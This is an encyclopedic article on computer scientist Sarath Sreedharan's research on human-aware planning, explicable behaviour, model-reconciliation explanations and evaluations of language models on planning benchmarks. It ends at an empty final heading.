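# Sarath Sreedharan: his career and research from Arizona State to Colorado State

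## From the Yochan lab to a faculty post at Colorado State

Sarath Sreedharan is an assistant professor of computer science at Colorado State University in Fort Collins. He works on sequential decision-making, the part of AI in which a system chooses a series of actions, each of which changes the situation for the next. He is particularly interested in the people who watch such a system or wait for its results, and who have their own ideas about what it can do. Researchers in this area use "human-aware AI" to mean a system that takes account of those ideas, as well as its own knowledge, when it decides what to do or say. Sreedharan learned this approach as a graduate student in Subbarao Kambhampati's Yochan lab at Arizona State University, and first used it to explain plans. From about 2023 he also applied it to value alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its users want,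 not just what they specified.

### Planning models and mental models

Most of this research starts from a planning model, a formal description from which a program can compute a plan. In his master's thesis, *An Investigation of Topics in Model-Lite Planning and Multi-Agent Planning* (2016), Sreedharan used a textbook definition with six parts: a set of states, an initial state, the goal states, a set of actions, a function f(a, s) that gives the result of taking action a in state s, and a positive cost for each action. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to a goal state. In practice, the modeller describes each action by its preconditions (what must hold before the action is possible) and its effects, rather than listing every state. These descriptions are usually written in a standard notation called PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), and a program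 called a planner searches for a plan.

Suppose a robot has to fetch a parcel from a storeroom and put it on somebody's desk. It can move, pick up and put down, and picking up has the precondition that the robot and the parcel are in the same room. The route back to the desk normally takes two minutes through the corridor and four through the lobby. But a cleaner has just waxed the corridor, so the robot has to move slowly there. In the robot's model the corridor now takes six minutes, so the fastest plan goes through the lobby.

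The woman at the desk has not heard about the wax, and she thinks the robot still expects the corridor to take two minutes. The planning model that she believes the robot has is called her mental model, and it may differ from the one the robot really has. Under her mental model, the trip through the lobby wastes two minutes. The robot could take the corridor anyway, which would take six minutes instead of four. That would be explicable behaviour, meaning behaviour close to what the observer expects given her mental model. Or the robot could take the lobby and tell her about the wax, which corrects the one part of her model that made the plan look wrong. Sreedharan and his co-authors call this second option model reconciliation. A planner that has only its own model cannot compare the two options, because its own model doesn't include what she expects.

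### Arizona State, 2015 to 2022

Sreedharan's first paper, on "capability models" in planning, came out in 2015. He wrote it with Kambhampati and Yu Zhang, who now runs his own robotics lab at Arizona State. Both men also advised his master's degree. Zhang's lab page, CRS's *Students & Advising*, lists Sreedharan as a master's student from fall 2015 to spring 2017, but Kambhampati's curriculum vitae (2024) dates the degree to 2016. The thesis committee, which the two men co-chaired, gave its approval in August 2016, which supports the earlier date. The university's computing school gave Sreedharan its outstanding master's student award in 2017, by which time he was working towards a doctorate.

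The thesis has two largely unrelated halves. One is about model-lite planning, Kambhampati's name for planning without a complete and correct model. Such models take a lot of work because an expert has to write them by hand, and a model made for one robot may be useless for another robot doing the same job. Instead, the expert can annotate an action with preconditions and effects that it *might* have. The description then stands for a set of possible models, and the planner looks for a robust plan, one likely to work whichever of them is true. Sreedharan added a way to rule out some of these models using records of plans that had succeeded in the past. The expert then no longer needed to draw up a careful list of annotations, since the program could start with all the possible ones and use the records to narrow them down.

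The other half is about when a task needs more than one agent. In the running example, a burglar wants to move a diamond from one room to another. Taking the diamond makes the security system lock the door, and the switch that reopens it is in the other room, so a burglar working alone is trapped. Sreedharan worked out conditions under which this kind of cooperation is necessary, built a planner for some of the cases, and ran it on the existing benchmarks for multi-agent planning. Most of those benchmarks covered only a small subset of the possible kinds of problem. He returned to the quality of benchmarks nearly ten years later.

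The half about incomplete models looks most like the later work. It dealt with how a machine can plan sensibly when its own description is faulty. From 2017 on, his papers with the lab addressed a similar question about the description in the user's head.

### What the lab was working on

The idea of human-aware AI predates Sreedharan's work. Kambhampati gave a talk titled "Human-Aware AI" at the University of Washington in November 2007, eight years before Sreedharan's first paper, and by 2014 he was speaking regularly about planning with a "human in the loop". His student Kartik Talamadupula wrote a dissertation, *Planning Challenges in Human-Robot Teaming* (2014), about robots and people working on the same task towards common goals. Kambhampati's February 2018 presidential address to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scholarly society,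 was on human-aware AI.

What a planner had to represent about a person changed around the time Sreedharan joined. Earlier human-aware planning typically used a model of the human's own task, as Tathagata Chakraborti, another of Kambhampati's students, observed in his dissertation, *Foundations of Human-Aware Planning*. A robot with such a model can stay out of a person's way or leave them a share of the work, but it can't anticipate how its own plan will look to them. In *Human-Aware Planning Revisited*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati therefore called for a third model besides the robot's and the human's, the mental model, which represents the human's idea of the robot's model. They argued that explanation in particular depends on this third model, since an explanation "cannot be a soliloquy" and has to start from what the listener already believes.

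Three collaborators matter for the rest of the story. Chakraborti was in the third year of his doctorate when he set out his plans in *Planning for Symbiotic Action*. He finished in 2018 and went to IBM Research, where he wrote *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, an empirical study of explanations, with Sreedharan and two others while at the laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Kambhampati's CV still listed him at IBM in November 2024. Anagha Kulkarni, whom Sreedharan thanked as a fellow member of Yochan in his master's thesis, took her doctorate in 2021 with work on human-aware AI systems. The same CV listed her as a research scientist at Invitae, a genetic-testing company. Siddharth Srivastava came to the subject from the theory of abstraction, which studies what one can safely leave out of a model. The summary of the project *Hierarchical Contrastive Explanations for Robot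 Human Communication* includes a paper by Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati on summarising a system's behaviour. The three also wrote journal articles on explaining decisions with simplified models.

### The dissertation

Sreedharan's 534-page doctoral dissertation, *Foundations of Human-Aware Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making Problems* (2022), is about explaining sequences of decisions. The better-known kind of explainable AI explains a single output, such as a refused loan. *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, an overview Sreedharan co-wrote with Baier, Keane and others, points out that a sequence of decisions raises difficulties that a single decision does not. For instance, a robot's turn into a lobby makes sense only as part of its whole trip.

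The dissertation sorts the difficulties by the gap between system and user that causes them. The first gap is in knowledge, because the woman at the desk does not know about the wax. Most of Sreedharan's early papers deal with this gap, and the remedy is model reconciliation. The second gap is in inference. If the robot has forty parcels to deliver, six lifts to choose from and a battery to recharge, she could know every fact and still not see why one order of deliveries is best. A simpler model might help her where more facts would not. The last gap is in vocabulary. A robot that has learned its behaviour from camera images may respond correctly to a shiny floor without having anything that corresponds to the word "waxed", so somebody first has to connect its internal representation to terms she uses.

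An explanation that closes one gap can leave the others open, so it makes sense to treat them separately. The dissertation also covers ways to make behaviour easier to interpret in the first place and ways to summarise policies, which give an action for every situation rather than one fixed sequence as a plan does. It ends with a survey of other researchers' work on explainable planning that uses the same framework.

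Arizona State's engineering schools gave Sreedharan's dissertation one of their Dean's Dissertation Awards for 2022. A year later it was a runner-up for the dissertation award of ICAPS, the main conference on automated planning. Chakraborti's and Kulkarni's dissertations had earlier been runners-up for the same award.

### Colorado State

Sreedharan joined Colorado State after his doctorate, and AAAI featured him among its highlighted new faculty in 2023. Colorado State University's *Current Computer Science Faculty and Staff* still listed him as an assistant professor in August 2026. In his entry there, he describes algorithms that account for user expectations when making decisions and explaining them. He now supervises doctoral students. One of them, Turgay Caglar (2025), studied in *Investigating the Applications of Model Reasoning for Human-Aware AI Systems* how an agent can support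 and adapt to its users by reasoning about its own model, which planning research traditionally treats as fixed.

The publication database page *Sarath Sreedharan* lists at least 92 of his papers between 2015 and 2025. His recent papers cover tutoring systems and computer network security, as well as explanation and alignment.

In 2022 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, selected Sreedharan as a Riser scholar. He was later named to "AI's 10 to Watch" for 2024, a list of rising researchers that the magazine *IEEE Intelligent Systems* compiles every two years. Dix and Zhang (2025) described the selection process in *AI's 10 to Watch for 2024* (this is Zhongfei Zhang of Binghamton University, not Sreedharan's adviser). Candidates had to have received their doctorate within the past ten years. A committee assessed more than 30 nominations by e-mail and in live meetings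 on scientific quality, reputation, impact and expert endorsements, and voted unanimously for the final ten. Chakraborti had been on the 2020 list, according to the IEEE Computer Society's *2024 Recipients of AI's 10 to Watch* (2025).

### Can language models plan?

In work somewhat separate from this, Sreedharan joined Karthik Valmeekam, Kambhampati and others in 2022 and 2023 to test whether large language models could plan. The group turned its tests into a public benchmark, PlanBench. The model gets a planning problem as text, such as restacking blocks one at a time or delivering packages, and has to return a sequence of actions that works. Some versions replace the meaningful names with misleading or meaningless ones, which makes no difference to a conventional planner but hurts a model that relies on familiar words. The title of the 2022 paper, *Large Language Models Still Can't Plan*,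 was a fair description of the models of the time but no longer describes the best ones. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, ran newer models on four PlanBench tasks, and Gemini 3 Flash, working alone, solved 97 to 99 per cent of the problems. GPT-5.4 alone solved only 7 to 49 per cent, but 90 to 100 per cent when language-model agents translated each problem into PDDL for a conventional planner to solve. These figures need some care because another language model, GPT-5-mini, marked the answers. GPT-5-mini was also tested and averaged about 77 per cent, far above the stronger GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4's low scores may owe more to the test conditions than to any limit on what the model can do.

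PlanBench is also easy by the standards of the planning community. Its block-stacking problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 new problems in eight domains, some with hundreds of blocks and plans of more than a thousand steps. They used a separate program to check every answer. GPT-3.5 solved none of the problems, GPT-5 solved 205, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. The best conventional planner in the comparison solved 234. When all the names were replaced with random strings, Gemini still solved 231, but GPT-5 fell to 152. The conventional planners ran on a single processor core, often finishing within seconds, while the language models used vastly more computing power.

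Corrêa and colleagues built this evaluation on guidelines that Sreedharan helped write. In *Make Planning Research Rigorous Again!*, Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2025), with Sreedharan as the last of five authors, argued that people who test language models on planning should adopt the habits of the older field. The paper reappeared in 2026 as a position paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning. In their conference slides, Katz and colleagues criticize test problems that may already be in a model's training data, loosely defined tasks, unreliable checking of answers and badly chosen baselines. The method Sreedharan recommended in 2025 soon produced strong evidence against the conclusion he had signed in 2022, at least as a claim about language models in general.

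Results still vary widely between models. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) found that Gemini 3.0 Pro consistently produced block-stacking plans at or near the shortest possible length. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (October 2026) tested four models with several prompting strategies and agent designs on problems that needed 2 to 30 actions, and most attempts failed. The most common error was choosing an action whose preconditions did not hold. No strategy reliably prevented this, and the most expensive ones cost 20 to 30 times as much without raising average success. Performance seemed to depend mainly on the underlying model. The paper recommends that developers of such agents add a validator, a program that checks each action against the planning model and blocks impossible ones.

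## Predictable behaviour and explanations: the work with Chakraborti and Kulkarni

The parcel robot could either take the route the woman at the desk expected or take a different one and explain it. Sreedharan worked on both approaches as a student, mostly with Chakraborti and Kulkarni. The group developed them separately at first and later combined them.

### Choosing a plan that people expect

Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues, in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, which they wrote in 2015 and published in 2017, give the example of a robot that has to darken a bright room. It can adjust the blinds, switch off the lights or stand in front of the window. Standing in front of the window may use the least battery power, but hardly anyone would expect it. The group wanted a planner that takes both considerations into account, by minimising

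cost(π) + α × dist(π, π′)

Here π is the robot's plan, π′ is the plan the person expects, and dist measures how different they are. The weight α sets how much the difference matters.

The robot has no direct access to the person's mental model, so it can't compute π′. The group instead used people's labels to learn the distance. A person watches the plan one action at a time and notes which task each action seems to serve, such as collecting a sample or storing it. If she can't think of one, she leaves the action blank. The plan's explicability is the share of actions that have a label, so a ten-step plan with two blanks scores 0.8. She can also note which task she expects next, which gives a separate predictability score. A conditional random field, a statistical model for labelling sequences, is trained on these examples to predict how people would label a new plan. The planner then uses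 the predicted scores to choose between finished plans or to steer its search while it builds one.

In the main test, a robot built towers from blocks on a table. Some blocks were heavy and took the robot more effort to lift, but they looked the same as the light ones, so the plan that took the least effort could seem needlessly long. The group expanded hand-labelled plans for 23 problems into about 15,000 training examples by swapping the names of the blocks. Thirteen people watched videos of two plans for each of eight new problems, one from a planner that minimised effort and one from the new planner. The new planner's plans had an average explicability of 0.98, against 0.78 for the least-effort plans. The participants also rated them easier to understand, at 9.65 out of 10 against 6.92.

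The difference would probably be smaller on ordinary problems, because the group picked test cases in which the optimal plan was likely to look odd. The participants also had only one label to choose from, "building tower". In a separate rover simulation, where the labels came from a set of rules rather than from people, plans designed to be predictable took up to 12 per cent more steps.

### Correcting the observer's beliefs

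As *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) notes, the system's own model may not allow any plan the user expects. If the corridor in the parcel example were completely blocked, the robot would have to use the lobby and explain why. Chakraborti and colleagues worked out a method for such explanations in a 2017 paper for the AI conference IJCAI. Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati expanded that paper into a journal article, *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2021).

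A model reconciliation problem consists of the robot's model R, the human's mental model H, and a plan π that is optimal in R. C(π, M) is the cost of the plan under a model M, which is infinite if the plan doesn't work there. C\*(M) is the lowest cost of any plan under M. The plan needs explaining when C(π, H) is greater than C\*(H), because the human can then think of a better one. An explanation is a set of corrections E to the human's model. It is complete if C(π, H + E) = C\*(H + E), so that the human can no longer think of a better plan. The aim is to find a complete explanation with as few corrections as possible.

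The papers' running example uses Fetch, a mobile robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. The 2021 article includes a photograph of one with a fractured head. Tucking in the arm also lowers the torso. To take a block to another place, the robot plans to pick up the block, tuck in its arm, move, and put the block down. If every action costs 1, the plan costs 4. Somebody who doesn't know about the robot's balance will think that the tuck is pointless and that the plan should cost 3.

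Her model lacks three facts: moving requires a tucked arm, moving requires a lowered torso, and tucking lowers the torso. She knows that the robot has a separate crouch action. The search starts from her model and tries the corrections one at a time, then in pairs, then all together. After each change, a planner checks whether the robot's plan is now optimal. With three missing facts, there are eight possible models.

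| What she has learned | Robot's plan in her model | Cheapest plan in her model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 3 |
| Moving requires a tucked arm | 4 | 4 |
| Moving requires a lowered torso | impossible | 4 |
| Tucking lowers the torso | 4 | 3 |
| Moving requires both a tucked arm and a lowered torso | impossible | 5 |
| Moving requires a tucked arm; tucking lowers the torso | 4 | 4 |
| Moving requires a lowered torso; tucking lowers the torso | 4 | 4 |
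| All three facts | 4 | 4 |

One correction is enough, because once she knows that moving requires a tucked arm, she agrees that the job takes four actions. The group calls this correction a minimally complete explanation.

It may not last, though, if she later finds out that moving also requires a lowered torso. She still doesn't know that tucking lowers it, so the robot's plan now looks impossible to her, and she expects a fifth action, the crouch. A minimally monotonic explanation is the shortest one that no later correction can overturn. Here it has two parts, for example that moving requires a lowered torso and that tucking lowers it. The search for one runs in the opposite direction, starting from the robot's model to find the largest set of facts that can safely go unsaid, whichever of them the person later discovers. The explanation includes everything else.

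In both searches, each correction must agree with the robot's model, so the explanations are true as far as the robot knows. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that without this rule, the same method could generate lies.

The explanations are much shorter than a full list of differences in some tasks but not in others. The group tested this on standard planning problems, making the human models by deleting preconditions and effects at random. After ten deletions, two or three corrections were enough for block stacking, and one or two for a planetary rover. In a delivery task with five deletions, the explanation needed four or five corrections, so it was barely shorter than the full list.

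### Tests with people

Random deletions are a poor substitute for a real listener, so Chakraborti and colleagues ran two studies with people and presented them at the 2019 conference on human-robot interaction. Both studies used an imaginary disaster in which a robot is inside a damaged building and its commander is outside with an old map. Rubble blocks some mapped routes, and collapsed walls have opened new ones.

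In the first study, participants played the robot. For each of 12 plans, they saw the true map, the commander's map and the plan, and marked corrections on the commander's map to convince her that the plan was the best one. Twelve participants could say as much as they liked, and they mostly listed every difference between the maps, which surprised the researchers. Another ten were told to use as little information as possible, and most of their answers were minimally complete explanations. This is weaker support for the theory than it seems, because the researchers told participants to explain by correcting a map. Many participants also wrote comments, some of which compared the plan's cost with that of a particular alternative.

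In the second study, 27 people played the commander in a game. For each of 12 maps, they decided whether the robot's plan was optimal or merely workable. They gained 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for requesting an explanation. Those who requested an explanation usually judged the plan correctly.

The theory was less successful at predicting when people would ask for an explanation. Participants requested one about a third of the time even when the plan was the best one on their own map. When it wasn't, they didn't ask in about 40 per cent of cases. The researchers attributed the unnecessary requests partly to caution, because participants faced a 400-point penalty for accepting an impossible plan. They thought the missing requests were probably due to the limits of people's reasoning, which is a problem for the method because it assumes that the listener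 can find the best plan as reliably as the planner can. All the explanations in the game were map corrections, so the study supports the claim that people can use such corrections but doesn't show whether, for example, a cost comparison would have worked better.

### Trading a costlier plan against a longer explanation

Explanations have a cost as well. A robot in a collapsed building may have a poor connection, and its commander may be busy. *Balancing Explicability and Explanation in Human-Aware Planning* (2017) therefore combines both options in a single search. It looks for a plan and an explanation that together minimise

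|E| + α × (C(π, R) − C\*(R))

Here |E| is the number of corrections, and the part in brackets is how much more the plan costs the robot than its best plan would. The plan must work in the robot's model and be optimal in the person's corrected model. A high α now favours the robot's lowest-cost plan, whereas in the 2015 formula it favoured the expected one.

In the parcel example, the lobby is the robot's best route and needs one correction, so the total is 1. The corridor needs no correction but takes two minutes longer than the lobby, so the total is 2α. The robot should take the corridor if α is below 0.5 and the lobby if it is above.

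There can also be options in between. In one of the group's rescue problems, rubble blocks the route that the commander expects. The robot can clear a different passage, which takes a lot of effort, and report one change to the map. Or it can go through a new opening and report three changes. Even the plan closest to the commander's expectations needs some explanation. Earlier planners that aimed only at expected behaviour, including one that Kulkarni and others built in 2016 around a known human model, could not explain their plans.

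*Balancing Explicability and Explanations* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2018), a later version of the report, gives average figures for the maps in the commander game. The robot's lowest-cost plans had a cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections. Balanced plans had a cost of 8.5 and needed one correction, and fully explicable plans had a cost of 16 and needed none. People still asked about the balanced plans roughly as often as about the lowest-cost ones, since both looked wrong on the old map.

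### When the robot doesn't know what the person believes

All of this work, except the method that learned from labels, requires the person's mental model. The 2017 IJCAI paper acknowledges that a robot would have to learn this model, but assumes the robot already has it in PDDL. The survey *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) also describes this as an assumption of the original work. The assumption is easiest to defend in the rescue setting, where the person and the robot start with the same blueprint. *On Model Reconciliation* (2022) says it is not always realistic, because a person may update her beliefs without the robot's knowledge, and proposes computing the explanation through a dialogue with her.

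The 2021 article by Sreedharan and colleagues already had a partial answer. It uses the kind of annotation from Sreedharan's master's thesis, but to mark what the person *might* believe. Four uncertain items give 16 possible mental models, and the robot looks for a single explanation that works for all of them. It only has to check the easiest model, in which every uncertain item helps the robot reach its goal, and the hardest, in which every one gets in the way. A plan that works in the hardest model works in all of them, and if it is also optimal in the easiest model, no other plan can be better in any of the rest. With 16 models, this shortcut reduced the computing time from 936 seconds to 292.

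The drawback is that the person may hear things she already knows. The robot can ask her some questions first and leave out what she doesn't need, although working out which questions to ask usually took longer still. The technique also works for a group. The robot treats whatever they all believe as certain and whatever only some of them believe as uncertain, and gives everyone the same explanation.

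This still requires the robot to have a list of the points on which the person might be mistaken. In *Model-Free Model Reconciliation*, Sreedharan, Hernandez and colleagues (2019) dropped the explicit mental model and had the system learn suitable explanations from its interactions with people. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* starts from the user's question instead. If the woman at the desk asks why the robot didn't take the corridor, the system temporarily adds "take the corridor" to its own model as a constraint and plans again. She can then see that the trip would have taken six minutes. According to the paper, this could be regarded as a special case of model reconciliation.

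### The cost of the search

Even with a perfectly known mental model, the search can take a long time. Each candidate model is a new planning problem, and every additional difference doubles the number of candidates. In the block-stacking tests, the search took 2 to 19 seconds with three differences and 48 seconds to almost two hours with ten.

A better algorithm could help, but probably only up to a point. Sreedharan, Bercher and Kambhampati (2022), in *On the Computational Complexity of Model Reconciliations*, showed that the basic problem belongs to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Problems at this level involve deciding whether some X works for every Y, in this case whether some small enough set of corrections leaves no rival plan better than the robot's. Even checking a proposed answer is hard, because it means ruling out all the rivals. Theorists generally believe that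 the hardest problems at this level are harder than NP-complete ones, for which a proposed answer is easy to check. This is a worst-case result, so many individual problems may still be quick to solve.

Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues used logic to search for explanations. *On the Relationship Between KR Approaches for Explainable Planning* (2020) describes how to turn a planning problem into a logical formula with a true-or-false variable for each action at each time step. Any set of values that makes the formula true corresponds to a plan, and programs called SAT solvers are good at finding such values. *On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation* (2020) uses a solver of this kind to find explanations. To accept that a plan is the shortest possible, the person must be able to deduce from her corrected beliefs that the goal can't be reached in fewer steps.

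The program proposes a small set of facts from the robot's model and tests whether they are enough. If they aren't, it works out a group of facts from which any successful explanation must include at least one. It then proposes the smallest set that contains at least one fact from every group found so far, which is called a hitting set. Each failure rules out many other candidates. The method isn't limited to planning, and its tests included general logic problems from a SAT competition. However, it still needs the person's model, and it judges optimality by the number of steps, so it wouldn't directly suit the parcel robot, whose routes differ in how many minutes they take.

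Progress on the search has been slow. Sreedharan and Bercher (2026), in *Compiling Model Reconciliation Explanation Problems into Stackelberg and FOND Planning Problems*, observe that most methods still rely on blind breadth-first search. They translate the task into types of problem for which planners already exist. In the Stackelberg version, a leader chooses the corrections and an opposing follower checks whether they explain the plan.

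### The monograph

Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, treat expected plans and explanations as two ways of achieving the same thing, behaviour that makes sense to the observer. They credit Chakraborti as the driving force behind several of the book's topics, although he couldn't take part in the writing. Their formula for a balanced plan adds up three costs:

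α × C(π) + β × C(E) + γ × C(remaining inexplicability)

These are the cost of the plan, the cost of communicating the explanation, and a penalty for anything that still looks odd after the explanation. Ideally, the communication cost includes the listener's effort as well as the robot's. The 2017 formula had no such penalty because it required the plan to look optimal once the robot had explained it. Under the new formula, the parcel robot can also go through the lobby without mentioning the wax, if appearing to waste two minutes matters less than interrupting the woman at her desk.

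The book also treats explanation as an action that a planner can choose. The planning model contains two versions of each fact, one for the real situation and one for what the observer believes. The robot can take an ordinary action only if the action is possible and the observer believes it is. Explanatory actions change what the observer believes about the robot's model. A standard planner can then decide what the robot should say, and when, while it decides what the robot should do.

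Some ordinary actions also serve as part of the explanation. Someone watching the Fetch tuck in its arm can see the torso go down, so the robot doesn't need to tell her about it. This version again assumes that the robot knows exactly what the observer believes. A separate chapter of the book addresses that assumption, covering incomplete mental models, substitutes learned from human data, and simplified models for when the robot knows very little about the person.

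## Explanations for different users: the work with Srivastava and at Colorado State

Sreedharan worked with Siddharth Srivastava, and later with his own students in Colorado, on explanations for users whose beliefs are unknown or who couldn't follow the system's full planning model. Model reconciliation in its original form doesn't suit these users.

### Working out what the user doesn't know

*Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2018) uses the example of a Mars rover that has to collect a rock sample. Sampling requires a battery level above 75 per cent, so the rover plans to drive to its lander and recharge before driving to the rock and taking the sample. An operator who hasn't thought about the battery asks why the rover doesn't follow a different plan, called the foil, and drive straight to the rock.

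The method treats the operator's understanding as a state abstraction, meaning the rover's planning model with some facts left out. Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2021) give a simple way to build one in *Using state abstractions to compute personalized contrastive explanations for AI agent behavior*. To leave out "battery above 75 per cent", the program deletes it from the starting state, the goal, and the preconditions and effects of every action. Because deleting a fact can remove obstacles but can't create any, every plan that works in the full model also works in the abstraction, along with some plans that wouldn't really work, such as the operator's.

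The rover has no record of which facts the operator is missing, only a list of five candidates: three battery levels, whether the sample container is full, and whether the solar panels are active. These give up to 32 possible abstractions. The foil narrows them down, because it must work in the operator's model. The program then chooses an explanation for the least informed user who could have proposed that foil. Extra facts can't make a failed plan work again, so an explanation that refutes the foil for this user also refutes it for anyone who knows more. For the same reason, later information can't overturn this explanation, whereas it can overturn a minimally complete one.

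One fact is enough here, so the rover explains only that sampling needs a battery level above 75 per cent, which it doesn't have. An engineer might instead propose charging from the solar panels on the way. The battery requirement wouldn't rule out that plan, so the rover would have to explain a problem with the panels, for instance that they aren't active.

A user may also propose several foils. The program must then find the set of facts that defeats them all with the lowest total weight, where a fact's weight is the number of changes it makes to the user's model. Two facts together never defeat a foil that neither defeats alone, so this is a version of set cover, the problem of choosing sets that together include every item on a list, with the lowest total weight. Finding the best answer is NP-hard. A greedy program repeatedly chooses the fact with the lowest weight per remaining foil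 defeated. It is faster on large problems, and there is a guaranteed limit on how much worse its answer can be.

Sreedharan and colleagues tested the method on 30 problems from each of five standard planning domains, assuming that the user might be unaware of half the kinds of fact in each. In the rover problems, defeating one foil took an average of 3.6 changes to the user's model, while telling her everything would have taken 169. With four foils, the exact search needed 10.9 changes and took 204 seconds, while the greedy search needed 11.4 and took 49 seconds. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, four foils required a larger share of the possible changes, 136 out of 221.

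The group also demonstrated the method on a Fetch robot that was putting away groceries. The robot couldn't find a grip that would let it put a jar of sugar on a high shelf, so it planned to ask a person for help. For a naive user who wondered why it didn't finish the job alone, the explanation was that the robot couldn't reach. An expert who suggested gripping the jar lower down got the more detailed explanation that the gripper would hit the table.

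The 2018 method assumes that the user's beliefs are incomplete but not wrong, and that the foil is impossible, not just higher in cost. The 2021 article extends the method to mistaken beliefs and to some differences in cost. Both versions still require someone to list the facts that a user might not know.

### Explaining why a task has no solution

Sometimes the system has no plan to defend. In *Why Couldn't You do that?* (2019), Sreedharan, Srivastava and colleagues describe a woman who asks for one taxi for herself and three friends, and hears that this is impossible. The paper appeared at IJCAI that year under the title *Why Can't You Do That HAL?*

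The program first looks for the simplest abstraction in which the task is still impossible. This identifies the facts the user needs to hear, in this case a new city rule that limits taxis to two passengers. It then moves to a slightly simpler model, without the rule, in which the task is possible. There it lists the landmarks, which are conditions that every successful plan must meet at some point. One of them is having three passengers in the taxi. Finally, it returns to the model with the rule and tests the landmarks in order until it finds one that the taxi can't reach. The explanation consists of the rule and the unreachable landmark.

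Landmarks from the simpler model are safe to use because that model allows every plan the fuller one allows. If every plan in the simpler model passes through a landmark, so does every plan in the fuller one.

The method can also explain why no plan fits a user's advice, such as "do it without going back to base". A foil is the extreme case, where the advice allows exactly one plan. Most people probably find it easier to give advice than a complete plan.

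Sreedharan and colleagues tested the explanations on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants read a conversation in which Bob had to explain to Alice why her idea for delivering a package wouldn't work. In the first study, 95 per cent of 39 participants preferred an explanation based on the unreachable landmark, with or without one failed example plan, to a list of three failed plans. In the second, about three-quarters of 60 participants preferred explanations that included the landmark to an example plan alone, and 44 per cent wanted both. The studies didn't test whether participants understood the explanations.

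### Simplifying more than the facts

*Explain it as simple as possible, but no simpler* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2025) is about what Sreedharan's dissertation called the gap in inference. Its example is a robot chef that says it can't bake a cake. The robot has no whisk, so it couldn't make the batter even if nothing ever slipped. But its model includes possible arm movements and the chance that something slips, and a user could read all of it and still not see the problem.

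The method combines four ways of simplifying a model:

- State abstraction leaves out facts.
- Determinization treats chance outcomes as if the robot could choose among them.
- Decomposition replaces the goal with a step on the way to it, such as making batter.
- Local approximation removes actions and facts that can't matter to the question.

These simplifications can make a task look easier than it is, but never harder. The explanation has to establish a claim κ, for example that the chance of success is zero or that every plan costs at least 60 minutes. A simplification T of a model M is sound if κ is true in M whenever it is true in T(M). If the robot can't make batter in the easier version of the task, it can't bake the cake in the real one. The user should also hear that the model is a simplification and see an example of the failure, such as an attempt that stops at the mixing step.

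The program searches for the version that is easiest to reason about. It can't measure human effort directly, so it uses substitutes such as the time a standard planner needs to check the claim. It tries state abstraction first because removing a true-or-false fact halves the number of possible situations.

To see whether the simplifications helped, Sreedharan and colleagues recruited 180 people for a timed quiz about a plan for catching a flight. In the scenario, a traveller asks why the trip can't take only an hour, and the system explains. One group of 30 got an explanation with all four simplifications, four groups got versions with one simplification missing, and the last group got the full model. The texts ranged from about 1,500 to 4,600 characters. The researchers excluded people who ran out of time or failed a check that they had read the instructions.

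| Explanation | People analysed | Correct answers | Average time of those who were correct | Satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four simplifications | 27 | 22 | 238 seconds | 85% |
| Without determinization | 27 | 23 | 281 seconds | 81% |
| Without local approximation | 27 | 24 | 370 seconds | 81% |
| Without decomposition | 24 | 17 | 249 seconds | 67% |
| Without state abstraction | 24 | 20 | 300 seconds | 67% |
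| Full model | 21 | 18 | 394 seconds | 90% |

The clear benefit of simplifying was speed. Sreedharan and colleagues also count the 22 correct answers with all four simplifications, against 18 with the full model, as evidence for simplifying. But the full-model group had more exclusions, and 86 per cent of those who remained answered correctly, compared with 81 per cent in the fully simplified group. If some of the excluded people ran out of time because their text was so long, these percentages may understate the benefit of simplifying.

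The slowest group was also the most satisfied. With so few people, the difference from the fully simplified group is too small to mean much, but the result is a reason not to rely on satisfaction to judge how good an explanation is. The 2019 studies have the same weakness because they only asked people what they preferred.

Finding a simpler model can take longer than solving the original problem. In Zenotravel, a standard domain about passengers and aircraft, simplification cut the average solving time from 534 seconds to about 1 second, but finding the simplification took more than three hours.

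### Using the user's own concepts

None of these methods closes the gap in vocabulary, because they all need a model written in terms that a person understands. In *Bridging the Gap* (2020), Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues build the necessary part of such a model from concepts that users supply. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, for example, a player might ask why the system jumped over a skull instead of walking left. The concepts could include "skull on the left" and "on a ladder", and for each one a classifier learns from examples to recognise when it applies.

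The program tries the failed action in many similar situations. If the action ever succeeds without a particular condition, the program rules that condition out as a precondition. Here only "no skull on the left" remains, so it becomes the explanation. If nothing remains, the system needs more concepts from the user. The program also estimates how likely its answer is to be right, since classifiers make mistakes and a condition may be present in every successful case by coincidence.

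In a test of this method, people played a version of Sokoban in which they had to turn on a switch before pushing a box. They got an explanation each time they broke a rule. The 23 people who got written explanations based on concepts finished in 44 seconds on average. Another 25 saw saliency maps, images that highlight the areas that most influence a system's decision, and took 134 seconds on average. The maps always highlighted the switch, but only the written explanations included the missing condition, so some of the difference may be due to how much information each type of explanation gave.

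### Explaining the designer's intentions

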